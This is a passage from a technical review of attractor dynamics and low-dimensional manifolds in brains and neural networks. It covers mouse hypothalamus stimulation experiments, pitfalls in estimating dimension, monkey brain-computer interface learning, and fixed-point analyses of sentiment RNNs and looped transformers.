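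Among 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking ($r^2 = 0.77$). Slow dynamics might make a mouse more aggressive, but longer fights could also lengthen the measured time constant, because they prolong stimulation and the resulting activity may look like memory in a fitted model. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that a definitive test would have to perturb the neurons themselves.

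### Pushing the state along the line and off it

Stimulating single cells precisely requires fixing a mouse's head in place, which prevents it from fighting. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, therefore had mice watch others fight. They first recorded neural activity in freely moving mice as they fought and then as they watched a fight. The slow dimension appeared in both situations, and about 70 per cent of the neurons that contributed to it were the same.

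The researchers then fitted the switching model to neural activity from nine head-fixed mice as the mice watched other animals fight. In each mouse, the fitted model had a slow dimension, $x_1$, and a faster one, $x_2$. After removing the fighting animals, the researchers used shaped laser light to stimulate the five suitable neurons that contributed most to one of the dimensions. Each pulse lasted 2 seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses.

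In eight mice, stimulating $x_1$ neurons moved the state along the line. Activity fell slowly after each pulse but did not return to its starting level, so the effects of successive pulses added up, levelling off after the third. In seven mice, stimulating $x_2$ neurons pushed the state off the line, and it returned before the next pulse. Stimulating random neurons in neither group had no effect on either dimension.

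In the most telling experiment, Vinograd and colleagues combined the two, first moving the state up the line with $x_1$ pulses and then pushing it off with an $x_2$ pulse. The state returned to its new position on the line, whereas a circuit with only one resting state would have returned to the original baseline. Rising sensory input could not explain the result either, because the fighting mice were gone.

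The researchers also stimulated single neurons to test whether the slow activity came from interactions between cells. Other $x_1$ neurons responded and stayed active, even those more than 50 micrometres away, where stray light was unlikely to reach. In about 36 per cent of the tested pairs of $x_1$ neurons, the effect was larger than the largest effect of any $x_1$ neuron on an $x_2$ neuron. These effects may pass through intermediate cells or other regions, so they do not establish direct connections.

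Simulations suggested that the signals between the cells are unusually slow. In the two-neuron circuit of the first section, shared activity decays with time constant $\tau/(1-w)$, where $\tau$ is the time constant of a single unit and $w$ is the strength of the feedback. The table shows values of $\tau$ and $w$ that give a decay time constant of 100 seconds, and the effect of making the feedback 1 per cent stronger.

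| Time constant of one unit | Feedback needed for 100 seconds | With 1 per cent more feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.999 | Activity grows without limit |
| 20 seconds | 0.8 | 104 seconds |

Slower signals remove the need for such exact tuning. Vinograd and colleagues found that their simulated networks matched the data when signals lasted about 20 seconds and fast inhibition limited the activity. Chemical messengers such as neuropeptides could act on this timescale. If so, much of the memory is stored in the cells' chemistry, and a state space built from activity alone omits part of the state.

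Mice with stronger influences between $x_1$ neurons also had longer time constants while watching fights ($r^2 = 0.87$ in eight mice). From this and the earlier correlation, Vinograd and colleagues suggest that connectivity may explain differences in aggressiveness. But the two correlations came from different mice, and one group fought while the other watched. Had they come from the same animals, correlations this strong would imply that connectivity and aggressiveness are correlated too. Stimulation also caused no obvious change in the head-fixed animals' behaviour. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the line attractor than for the claim that a mouse's position on it controls aggression.

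### When a good fit is wrong

The stimulation was necessary because a model fitted to recordings can find an attractor in the wrong place. Let $y$ be a recorded neuron with a short memory, driven by an unrecorded neuron $h$ with a long one:

$$h_{t+1} = 0.99\,h_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + 0.5\,h_t$$

After a few steps, $y$ is almost exactly 1.02 times $h$, so $y_{t+1} = 0.99\,y_t$. A one-variable model fitted to $y$ predicts it almost perfectly and gives it a time constant of about 100 steps, but the neuron's own time constant is 1.4 steps. If an experimenter adds 1 to $y$, the model predicts that 0.90 will remain after ten steps, when only 0.001 does.

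In that example a slow process does exist, although not in the recorded cell. Qian and colleagues (2024) showed that recording only part of a circuit can also produce an attractor where the full circuit has none. A chain of ten neurons shows how a slow signal can arise from fast parts. Each neuron excites the next, and none receives feedback:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + x_{k-1}$$

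Every eigenvalue is −1, so the circuit has no slow direction. A pulse to the first neuron still travels down the chain, and the summed activity hardly changes until the pulse reaches the end.

| Summed activity | t = 0 | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, pulse to neuron 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Chain, pulse to neuron 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
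| Line attractor that preserves the sum, either pulse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An exponential curve through the sum at times 0 and 5 has a time constant of about 155, although no single neuron's time constant is longer than 1. Observing the sum for longer or stimulating the last neuron would reveal the error, but a short recording of natural behaviour may not contain the data for either test.

Inferring wiring from activity is also risky. Das and Fiete (2020) found that it produces systematic errors in strongly recurrent networks. Neurons in such a network can rise and fall in activity together because they belong to the same pattern, and a fitted model may then infer a connection between cells that aren't connected. Recording more cells may not solve this, because the model's equations may differ from the real ones. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct model either, as Versteeg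 and colleagues showed with simulated circuits.

### What full access to a transformer solves

A researcher who studies a transformer can avoid several of these problems. With the full access described in the first section, they can record every unit and don't need to infer connections from correlations.

Some of the problems come back when the researcher reduces the hidden states to a few principal components and fits a model to those. The discarded components then play the part of unrecorded neurons. Let $p$ be the components kept and $q$ those dropped. For a linear rule,

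$$p_{t+1} = A_{pp}\,p_t + A_{pq}\,q_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = A_{qp}\,p_t + A_{qq}\,q_t$$

PCA makes $p$ and $q$ uncorrelated over the data, so a least-squares fit to $p$ alone can recover $A_{pp}$ correctly. But after two steps, the effect of $p_t$ on $p_{t+2}$ is

$$A_{pp}^2 + A_{pq}A_{qp}$$

and the fitted model includes only the first term. Influence that passes through the dropped components is missing, and the eigenvalues of $A_{pp}$ need not be eigenvalues of the full system. The chain shows how large the error can be. Projecting its exact matrix onto the direction of summed activity gives a decay rate of 0.1 instead of 1, so even a perfectly known rule can acquire a false slow direction.

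Keeping only the components with the most variance can discard important ones. In the hypothalamic recordings, the direction that a decoder used to distinguish attack from sniffing explained only 0.3 per cent of the variance. A model fitted only to the newest token's vector also omits the part of the state held in earlier tokens.

In a transformer, though, the researcher can measure how much the reduction matters. If the columns of $P$ are the directions kept, at right angles and of length 1, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the full update, then

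$$P^{\mathsf T}J\,(I - PP^{\mathsf T})$$

gives the influence of the dropped directions on the kept ones. If this matrix is close to zero at the states of interest, the reduced description is self-contained there, at least for small displacements. If it is not, pushing the full state along a dropped direction will move the kept components in ways that the reduced model cannot predict.

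## Low-dimensional manifolds and what their dimension means

When neuroscientists record a hundred neurons during a task, a few shared patterns usually account for most of the variation in the neurons' activity. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, called this an almost universal result of experiments that control behaviour tightly and average over many trials. Their examples include insect olfactory systems and mammalian prefrontal, motor and visual cortex.

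The weak form of the *manifold hypothesis* is that a few coordinates summarise such recordings well. The strong form is that the circuit confines its activity to a few patterns, and that the brain uses those patterns to compute. The weak form can be true when the strong form is false. For example, ten thermometers in one room rise and fall together, so a single number summarises their readings even though no thermometer constrains another.

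Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, reserve "manifold" for cases close to the strong form. The structure must recur across sessions, animals or halves of the data, must have a shape that linear projections miss, and must demonstrably constrain the activity. They call anything less a subspace. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, add that a manifold with no link to a causal mechanism is only a description and gives experimenters nothing to test.

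### Two ways to count dimensions

PCA assigns a variance $\lambda_i$ to each component, in decreasing order. The share of the variance that the first $k$ of $n$ components explain is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n}$$

and researchers often define the dimension as the smallest $k$ for which this share reaches a threshold such as 90 per cent. The *participation ratio* needs no threshold:

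$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $m$ components have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is $m$. For variances of 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 41.5, so the ratio is $10^2/41.5$, or about 2.4.

| Variances of the components | Components needed for 90 per cent | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 5 |
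| 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| One of 50, and 500 of 0.1 each | 401 | 4.0 |

In the last row, one pattern has half of the variance and 500 tiny patterns share the rest. The participation ratio squares each pattern's variance, so the tiny patterns add almost nothing to its sum of squares, while the threshold counts 400 of them. The same data therefore have four dimensions by the participation ratio and 401 by the threshold.

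Because both measures are based on PCA, they tend to overcount the dimensions of a curved manifold. An essay in The Transmitter therefore distinguishes three kinds of dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons, the embedding dimension is the number of flat directions the manifold occupies, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. The same activity can be high-dimensional in one sense and low-dimensional in another.

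A ring shows how far apart these numbers can be. Suppose neurons have evenly spaced preferred headings, and each neuron's response is a Gaussian function of heading, centered on its preferred heading, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ radians. As the animal turns, the same bump of activity moves around the population. By symmetry, the principal components are waves around the ring: a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle, a pair that complete two, and so on. The variance of each wave with $k$ cycles is proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2 k^2}$.

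| Standard deviation of the tuning curve | Components needed for 90 per cent | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 2 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 30 degrees | 4 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 10 degrees | 13 | 13.6 | 1 |

When tuning is narrow, neurons that prefer distant headings are never active together, so the curve has to keep bending into new directions as the heading changes. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, found that such curvature normally results from the way populations encode variables. The head-direction ring in the mouse thalamus is an example. According to Langdon and colleagues, it twists through many dimensions, and cells that respond to more than one heading contribute to its shape.

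Other methods try to estimate the intrinsic dimension directly, but noise and curvature make this difficult. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) compares such methods on benchmark shapes whose known dimensions range from 1 to 70.

### Learning inside and outside the manifold

The best evidence for the strong form comes from an experiment in which monkeys had to produce patterns of activity that they did not normally use. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex of two monkeys and let the animals steer a cursor to eight targets through a brain-computer interface. Leaving out some details, the interface converted activity into movement in two steps:

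$$z = Ex, \qquad v = Dz$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the units, $z$ the strengths of ten shared patterns, and $v$ the velocity of the cursor. At the start of each day the researchers estimated the patterns from that day's activity and chose a $D$ that let the monkey control the cursor well. Then they changed one of the two matrices.

Changing $D$ is a *within-manifold* perturbation. The monkey can still succeed with its usual patterns, but has to learn how each one now moves the cursor. Changing $E$ is an *outside-manifold* perturbation, because good control now requires the units to fire together in combinations outside the usual ten patterns.

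Both changes impaired the monkeys' control at first. Within a session, they largely recovered from the within-manifold changes but improved little, if at all, after the outside-manifold ones. The difference was clear in both animals, over 42 sessions of one kind and 54 of the other. When the researchers restored the original mapping, performance dipped briefly after within-manifold sessions but not after outside-manifold ones. Such a dip is expected if the monkeys had learned something they now had to undo.

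Sadtler and colleagues also controlled for other possible causes of the difference in difficulty. The two kinds of change impaired performance equally at first, lay at similar angles to the original mapping, and required similar changes in the tuning of single units. The monkeys hardly moved their hands in either case.

The result does not depend on the manifold having exactly ten dimensions. The best estimate varied between 4 and 16 from day to day, and the researchers declined to name a "true" dimension for motor cortex, since it probably depends on what the animal is doing and perhaps on its skill. They tested learning over hours, and suggest that practice over several days might let the manifold expand or turn. Oby and colleagues later found that monkeys could not reverse the order of their neural states, which suggests that the sequence of states is constrained too.

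In simulations from *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a recurrent network made larger errors after outside-manifold changes than after within-manifold ones, even when its dynamics were unconstrained. So worse performance with unfamiliar patterns does not by itself prove that the circuit's dynamics prevent them.

In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns of activity across several wrist and reaching movements. This is a different kind of support, because a manifold that merely reflected one task should have changed with the task. The movements are related, though, which could also explain the similarity.

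In *A neural manifold view of the brain*, Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025) argue for something close to the strong form as a general claim. They note that low-dimensional structure has been found in more and more brain regions, behaviours and species, and they explain this by proposing that manifolds are a real biological entity. They define a manifold as the set of collective states *possible* for a population, given intrinsic constraints such as its connections and extrinsic ones such as the behaviour. But a recording contains only the states the animal visited, and the experimenter chooses much of the behaviour. Low dimension in many species is therefore weak evidence about wiring if all the animals performed simple tasks. The brain-computer experiment is stronger evidence because it required states that the animals had not visited.

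Whether a low-dimensional representation helps a network is a separate question. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict ten-dimensional signals from three-variable systems. The network could predict systems it had never seen only when it had an extra trainable layer, whose activity settled into a few dimensions. However, without that layer only the final readout was trained, so the benefit may have come from the additional learning rather than from the low-dimensional activity. The network also did best when the layer was as wide as the input, so a narrow bottleneck was unnecessary.

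### How much variety the task allows

Gao and Ganguli showed that a simple task puts a ceiling on dimension, whatever the circuit. Suppose that activity varies smoothly, so that similar reaches, and moments close together in time, produce similar states. The number of clearly different states is then limited by how many stretches of similar activity fit into the task. Up to a constant factor, this gives the *neuronal task complexity*

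$$NTC \propto \prod_k \frac{L_k}{\ell_k}$$

where $L_k$ is the range of task variable $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the distance along it over which activity stays similar. For example, let a monkey reach in all directions for 600 milliseconds. If activity stays similar over 90 degrees and over 150 milliseconds, the product is $4 \times 4 = 16$. Recording ten thousand neurons instead of a hundred would not raise this limit.

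Gao and Ganguli concluded that low task complexity explained the low dimension of recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions. *How the brain might work* (2017) warns more generally that the low-dimensional signals seen in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks, since the dimension of average activity seems to reach the ceiling set by the task. *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) supports this. Activity occupied more dimensions between stimuli than during them, so the stimuli were restricting a population capable of higher-dimensional activity.

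The ceiling is a useful baseline for the measured dimension. If the two are close, the population's activity is about as varied as the task and the smoothness of its responses permit. Only a dimension well below the ceiling needs a further constraint to explain it. The same theory explains why small recordings can be informative. If the manifold is not specially aligned with single neurons, the number of neurons needed to recover its shape grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. A plot made from a hundred cells may therefore accurately show the circuit's activity during a simple task and still miss most of what the circuit can do.

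Neural activity can be high-dimensional when the task is less simple. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) showed natural images to awake mice and recorded large populations of neurons. The variance of the $n$th principal component fell as $1/n$, with no obvious point at which the signal stopped. If a thousand components follow this rule exactly, the participation ratio is 34, but it takes 473 components to explain 90 per cent of the variance.

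*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that the linear dimension of these recordings, of about 10,000 neurons each, rose from around 30 for sets of 32 images to around 1,000 for 2,800 images. Noise does not explain the larger figure, because Stringer and colleagues had shown each image at least twice and looked for activity that recurred. The smaller figure is close to the maximum possible, because the average responses to 32 images cannot span more than 31 dimensions once the overall mean has been subtracted.

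### More neurons, more time and random wiring

Recording more neurons, like using a richer stimulus set, can reveal more dimensions. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the dimension kept growing with the number of neurons. Half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour. The rest was spread over a growing number of fine patterns with no immediate link to behaviour, and nobody knows how many of these matter to the animal.

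Both sides of the argument can find support in those numbers. Sixteen dimensions with half of the variance contribute at least $16 \times (1/32)^2 = 1/64$ to the sum of squared shares, so the participation ratio cannot exceed 64, however long the tail is. This also makes it easier to reconcile the result with *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, which reports that the participation ratio in mouse recordings grows more slowly than the number of neurons. If all $N$ neurons have equal variance and their pairwise correlations have a typical (root-mean-square) size $\rho$, then

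$$PR = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the ratio is 50 for a hundred neurons and 91 for a thousand, and it never exceeds 100. Very weak correlations are enough to limit the ratio, even as the number of detectable patterns keeps rising.

Recording time imposes another limit. If activity stays similar for about 100 milliseconds, a one-second reach supplies only about ten independent samples of it. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, worked out the consequences for a network of 800 neurons whose connection strengths are random numbers. When the connections are strong enough, activity in such a network fluctuates irregularly without ever settling. For recordings much longer than the correlation time $\tau$, their formula amounts to

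$$\frac{1}{D_T} \approx \frac{1}{D_\infty} + \frac{\tau}{T}$$

where $D_T$ is the participation ratio over a recording of length $T$ and $D_\infty$ is its value over an endless one. With $T = 10\tau$, a circuit with a long-run dimension of 20 appears to have 6.7 dimensions, and one with a long-run dimension of 1,000 appears to have 9.9. A fiftyfold difference has shrunk to about three dimensions.

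The random network matched the dimension of activity recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of reaching monkeys, except over windows shorter than the correlation time. The match is least certain for strong inputs, where the theory is less reliable. It shows that low dimension in recordings this short is not evidence of specially organised wiring. Motor cortex may still not be wired randomly, because a population of independent neurons would have nearly the same dimension. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the dimension over several window lengths, together with the correlation time. They also suggest comparing the directions in which activity fluctuates in different contexts, which can be more sensitive to the wiring than the number of dimensions.

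Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, doubts the search for a few hidden variables behind neural activity. The human retina has about a million output neurons. Neurons of the same type respond to areas that barely overlap, so their signals differ and can't be reduced to a small set of variables. Meister finds it implausible that visual cortex uses a billion neurons to process this input while prefrontal cortex uses a billion to represent three variables. Researchers who vary only a few things in an experiment can find at most a few variables.

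This is convincing for the retina, but circuits differ. The fly's compass seems to represent little more than an angle, and the laser experiments directly support that interpretation. For prefrontal cortex, Meister's argument is only plausible, and only experiments with richer tasks could show whether it is right.

### Low-dimensional pictures of language models

Everything that can make a brain recording look low-dimensional can do the same to a language model's hidden states. If a researcher changes only one number in a prompt template, and the hidden states vary smoothly with that number, the states at the final token lie along a curve, whatever the model does with them. The curve on which a language model represents the number of characters in a line is also one-dimensional because it tracks a single count, so the interesting facts are how the curve bends and how the model uses it.

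Small samples have a similar effect. PCA on the states from $P$ prompts cannot find more than $P - 1$ dimensions, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes estimates from finite data as systematically biased. Pure noise, equally strong in all $d$ directions, shows how large the bias can be. Its measured participation ratio is approximately

$$\frac{Pd}{P+d}$$

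For hidden vectors with 4,096 entries, the estimated dimension of unstructured noise is 49 with 50 prompts and 446 with 500. The smaller sample makes the noise look as if it used only about 1 per cent of the available dimensions.

Using every token of a long text doesn't necessarily solve this, because neighbouring tokens may have similar hidden vectors. If the similarity lasts for about 50 tokens, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens is equivalent to about 20 independent samples, and by the formula for recording time its participation ratio will be 20 at most. The path of a single prompt through the layers has the same problem, because consecutive states in the residual stream may differ little, so 80 layers may provide only a few independent points.

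These explanations are much easier to check in a language model than in a monkey, because new prompts take almost no effort to create and the same network can run all of them.

| Possible cause of the low dimension | Comparison | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow prompts | Vary topic, format and task, while keeping the number of states the same | The dimension rises with the variety of the prompts |
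| Too few samples | Add more prompts of the same kind | The dimension keeps rising and does not level off |
| Smoothness over tokens or layers | Analyse surrogate data with the same smoothness, and states spaced further apart | The surrogates have an equally low dimension |
| The architecture alone | Run the same prompts through the same network with random weights | The untrained network has a similar dimension |
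| A few directions with very large variance | Rescale the directions to equal variance in a separate, broad set of texts, then measure again | The low dimension disappears |

Even if the dimension remains low in all of these comparisons, that supports only the weak form, or at most the claim that training has produced a constraint. To find out whether the model uses the subspace, a researcher has to intervene. One test is to delete the part of each state that lies outside the subspace and check whether the model still gives the same answers. Another is to push the state by equal amounts inside and outside the subspace. If the model uses the subspace, pushes inside it should change the answers in predictable ways, while pushes outside it should have little effect on later layers or be largely removed by them. A subspace that contains 95 per cent of the variance could still fail these tests.

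A researcher could also repeat the monkey experiment more literally by attaching a fixed linear readout to one layer and training the layers below it to produce new outputs. One version of the readout would respond to new mixtures of the model's usual patterns, and the other would need patterns that the model rarely or never produces. As in the experiment by Sadtler and colleagues, the two versions would be matched for initial error and for the size of the change required. If the model still learned the first much faster, its usual patterns would constrain what it can readily learn.

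## Recurrent language models, where fixed-point analysis applies directly

An RNN that reads text has a fixed update rule, so researchers can search it for fixed points, as Mante and colleagues did with their network for the moving-dots task. The first detailed studies of this kind appeared in 2019 and 2020, when transformers were already replacing RNNs. The networks were small, and they classified reviews and news articles but could not write text. The studies are still good examples of a complete dynamical explanation.

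*Looped transformers* have since returned to using a fixed rule, running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Some designers treat a state that has stopped changing as a sign that the model has finished reasoning.

### Counting words along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of RNN to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM is an RNN with gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

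Two or three principal components explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the trained network's hidden states. When untrained networks were given the same reviews, their hidden states varied along many more dimensions, so the reviews alone do not explain the low dimensionality. The task might explain it, since the network has to output only one number.

To find the mechanism, the researchers set the input to zero and searched for states that hardly moved. They found about 500, spread along a curve. When they started the network from a state it had visited during a real review and gave it no more words, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. The network had learned a line attractor, and the state's position along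 it reflected the running balance of positive and negative words.

Near a fixed point, the displacement $\Delta h_t$ of the state approximately follows

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the current word, $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the old state and $J^{\text{inp}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the word. A word read $k$ steps before the end then contributes

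$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^{\mathsf T} J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

to the final state, where $\lambda_a$ are the eigenvalues of $J^{\text{rec}}$ and $r_a$ and $\ell_a$ its right and left eigenvectors. The slowest left eigenvector has the same role as the selection vector in the moving-dots network. It determines how far each word moves the state along the line. Positive and negative words had opposite projections onto it, and the matching right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points.

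The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end the first word keeps $e^{-0.175}$, or 84 per cent, of its effect along the slowest direction and 17 per cent along the next two.

The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over many steps, and the predicted trajectory diverged from the real one. A linearised LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the task needs little nonlinearity and the poor result comes from the approximation. The linear description explains the effect of each word but can't replace the network over a whole review.

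A *bag-of-words* model gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores, ignoring word order. On Yelp it reached 93.4 per cent accuracy, against 95.1 for the LSTM and 95.8 for a GRU, a similar gated network. On film reviews from IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four RNNs. The IMDB networks may therefore have done little more than add up word scores, but the gated networks trained on Yelp must have used something else as well.

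### How "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied what a GRU captures that a bag-of-words model misses. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 per cent, close to the bag-of-words level, so its advantage came from word order.

They first trained networks on a toy language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. These modifiers pushed the state off the line attractor, rather than along it, into a region where the network responded differently to the next word. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", matching the number of words each modifier was supposed to affect.

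A simplified version of their model for real reviews shows why this works. Let $m$ be the distance from the line in the modifier direction. A word $x$ then changes the sentiment score by

$$a_x + m\,b_x$$

where $a_x$ is the word's usual effect and $b_x$ is the change that the modifier makes to it. Suppose "good" has $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, "not" sets $m$ to 1, and $m$ then decays with a time constant of 4.3 tokens, the average that the researchers measured for the slower of two modifier directions.

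| Position of "good" after "not" | m | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Second word | 0.79 | −0.59 |
| Third word | 0.63 | −0.26 |
| Fifth word | 0.39 | +0.21 |

No single linear rule can do this, because the effect contains a product of the state and the input. The model captured 83 per cent of the variation in $J^{\text{inp}}$ across modifiers with one such product term and 98 per cent with three.

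To find modifiers in real text, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J^{\text{inp}}$. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" scored high, and so did less obvious words such as "zero", as in "zero stars". The states that followed these words lay close to a plane, with states after negators in one part and states after intensifiers in another. This structure was not visible in the plot of the first two principal components, because excursions off the line are brief and small and so contribute too little variance for PCA to pick them out.

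The researchers then removed the modifier directions from the state at every step. The network still added up good and bad words but no longer reacted to "not" or "extremely", and its accuracy fell about as far as when they shuffled the words. Removing random directions had a negligible effect. They also added decaying modifier effects to the bag-of-words model, which raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent. The GRU scored 95.84, so these effects account for about nine tenths of its advantage over the original bag-of-words model.

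The network also used states that had not settled. A word's influence on the output was large at first and took about 50 tokens to shrink to its lasting value, so the last words of a review counted for more. When the researchers appended 50 blank tokens to let the state settle, the GRU misclassified 20 more test reviews, only 0.05 per cent of the test set.

### More than two classes

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort news articles into three topics. The fixed points formed a triangle rather than a line, with one topic at each corner, and words such as "football" pushed the state towards the matching corner. Three topics need only two dimensions because raising all three scores by the same amount does not change the choice. In general, $N$ separate classes gave a shape with $N-1$ dimensions.

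The shape formed by the fixed points depended on the kind of label. The fixed points lay in a plane when the network predicted star ratings, and they resembled a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent when a text could have several labels at once. Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from word counts in the training data. The geometry therefore reflects the dataset, much as Gao and Ganguli argued for monkeys performing simple tasks. But linearisation gave separate evidence for integration, because it showed that activity decayed slowly along the surface and quickly in almost every other direction.

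Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, later trained small RNNs to recognise which of seven things a user wanted from a voice assistant, such as a weather forecast or a song. The rule predicts six dimensions, but four or five were often enough to explain 95 per cent of the variance, and the number varied with the type and size of the network.

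The fixed points matter more here than the dimension. In a GRU with 16 units, the final states of the test sentences formed a well-separated cluster for each of the seven intents, but a search from more than 25,000 starting states found only three stable fixed points and four saddles. At most three clusters can therefore surround their own stable point. Unless the search missed some stable points, the network gives most of its answers from states that would keep changing if it ran on without input, so a cluster of final states is not evidence of an attractor.

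### A fixed rule inside a transformer

A looped transformer, unlike an ordinary one, has a single rule whose fixed points we can look for. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, describe the usual design. An optional set of layers called the *prelude* turns the prompt into a starting state $h^{(0)}$, a shared block $\Phi$ updates the state $T$ times,

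$$h^{(t+1)} = \Phi(h^{(t)})$$

and another optional set, the *coda*, prepares the result for the prediction of the next token. The state $h$ contains the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, so it does not have the gap that arises from following only the newest token. For 1,000 tokens with 2,048 numbers each, it has about 2 million dimensions. Its Jacobian would have 4 trillion entries, and researchers therefore compute the effect of the Jacobian on chosen directions without ever writing it out.

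As in any system that moves in discrete steps, a fixed point $h^*$ is stable if

$$\rho(J) = \max_i |\lambda_i| < 1$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at $h^*$ and $\rho$ is called the *spectral radius*.

If the prompt enters a looped model only through the starting state, a stable fixed point can erase it. For example, if the state is a single number that follows the rule $h^{(t+1)} = 0.5\,h^{(t)}$, every starting value decays to 0 and the information about the prompt is lost. Some designs feed the prompt back in at every loop. If the rule becomes $h^{(t+1)} = 0.5\,h^{(t)} + x$, where $x$ is the prompt, the state settles at $2x$, so the answer still depends on the prompt. To retain information about the prompt without this repeated input, a looped model needs either many separate fixed points or a direction in which the state doesn't decay.

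Designers use looping because it adds computation without adding parameters or text. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) estimates that $L$ loops take about $L$ times the computation of one pass, with the same stored weights. But more loops are not always better. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares versions of a programming model trained with different numbers of loops. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, two loops raised the score from 43.0 to 64.4 per cent, but the version with three loops scored 27.6. Each version ran with the number of loops it had been trained for, so the decline does not come from running a model for too long. The paper attributes it to the way this design links one loop to the next, which has a drawback that eventually outweighs the benefit of further refinement.

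### Orbits, drifts and cycles

The shape of the path near a fixed point depends on the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude. As that magnitude rises to 1, the fixed point loses stability in a way that also depends on the eigenvalue's type.

| Leading eigenvalue | Path near the fixed point | What typically happens when the magnitude reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Drifts in from one side | A stable and an unstable fixed point merge and vanish (a *fold*) |
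| Negative | Jumps from side to side | The state alternates between two values |
| Complex pair | Spirals in | The state circles on a closed curve (a *Neimark–Sacker bifurcation*) |

The same kind of system can therefore produce either an orbit or a drift, and each may be only the last visible part of an approach to a fixed point.

In 2025 Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, cite it among the models whose states follow orbits in several dimensions or drift along nearly straight lines, particularly on tokens that need more computation. The link with difficulty suggests that the motion contributes to the answer, but a hard token might simply leave the state further from its fixed point, so that it takes longer to spiral in. The orbits may also be an artifact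 of PCA, which can make any smooth path look like a loop. To test whether the motion contributes to the answer, an experimenter would have to remove the rotating part of the state in an early loop and check whether the answer changes.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found a different kind of cycle. In many of the models they studied, each layer of the repeated block converged to its own fixed point, so that the state kept tracing the same closed path through the block. This follows from the design once the block as a whole has settled. Suppose a block has three layers, $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, and $h^*$ is a fixed point of the whole block. The state after each layer is then

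$$h^* \to T_1(h^*) \to T_2(T_1(h^*)) \to h^*$$

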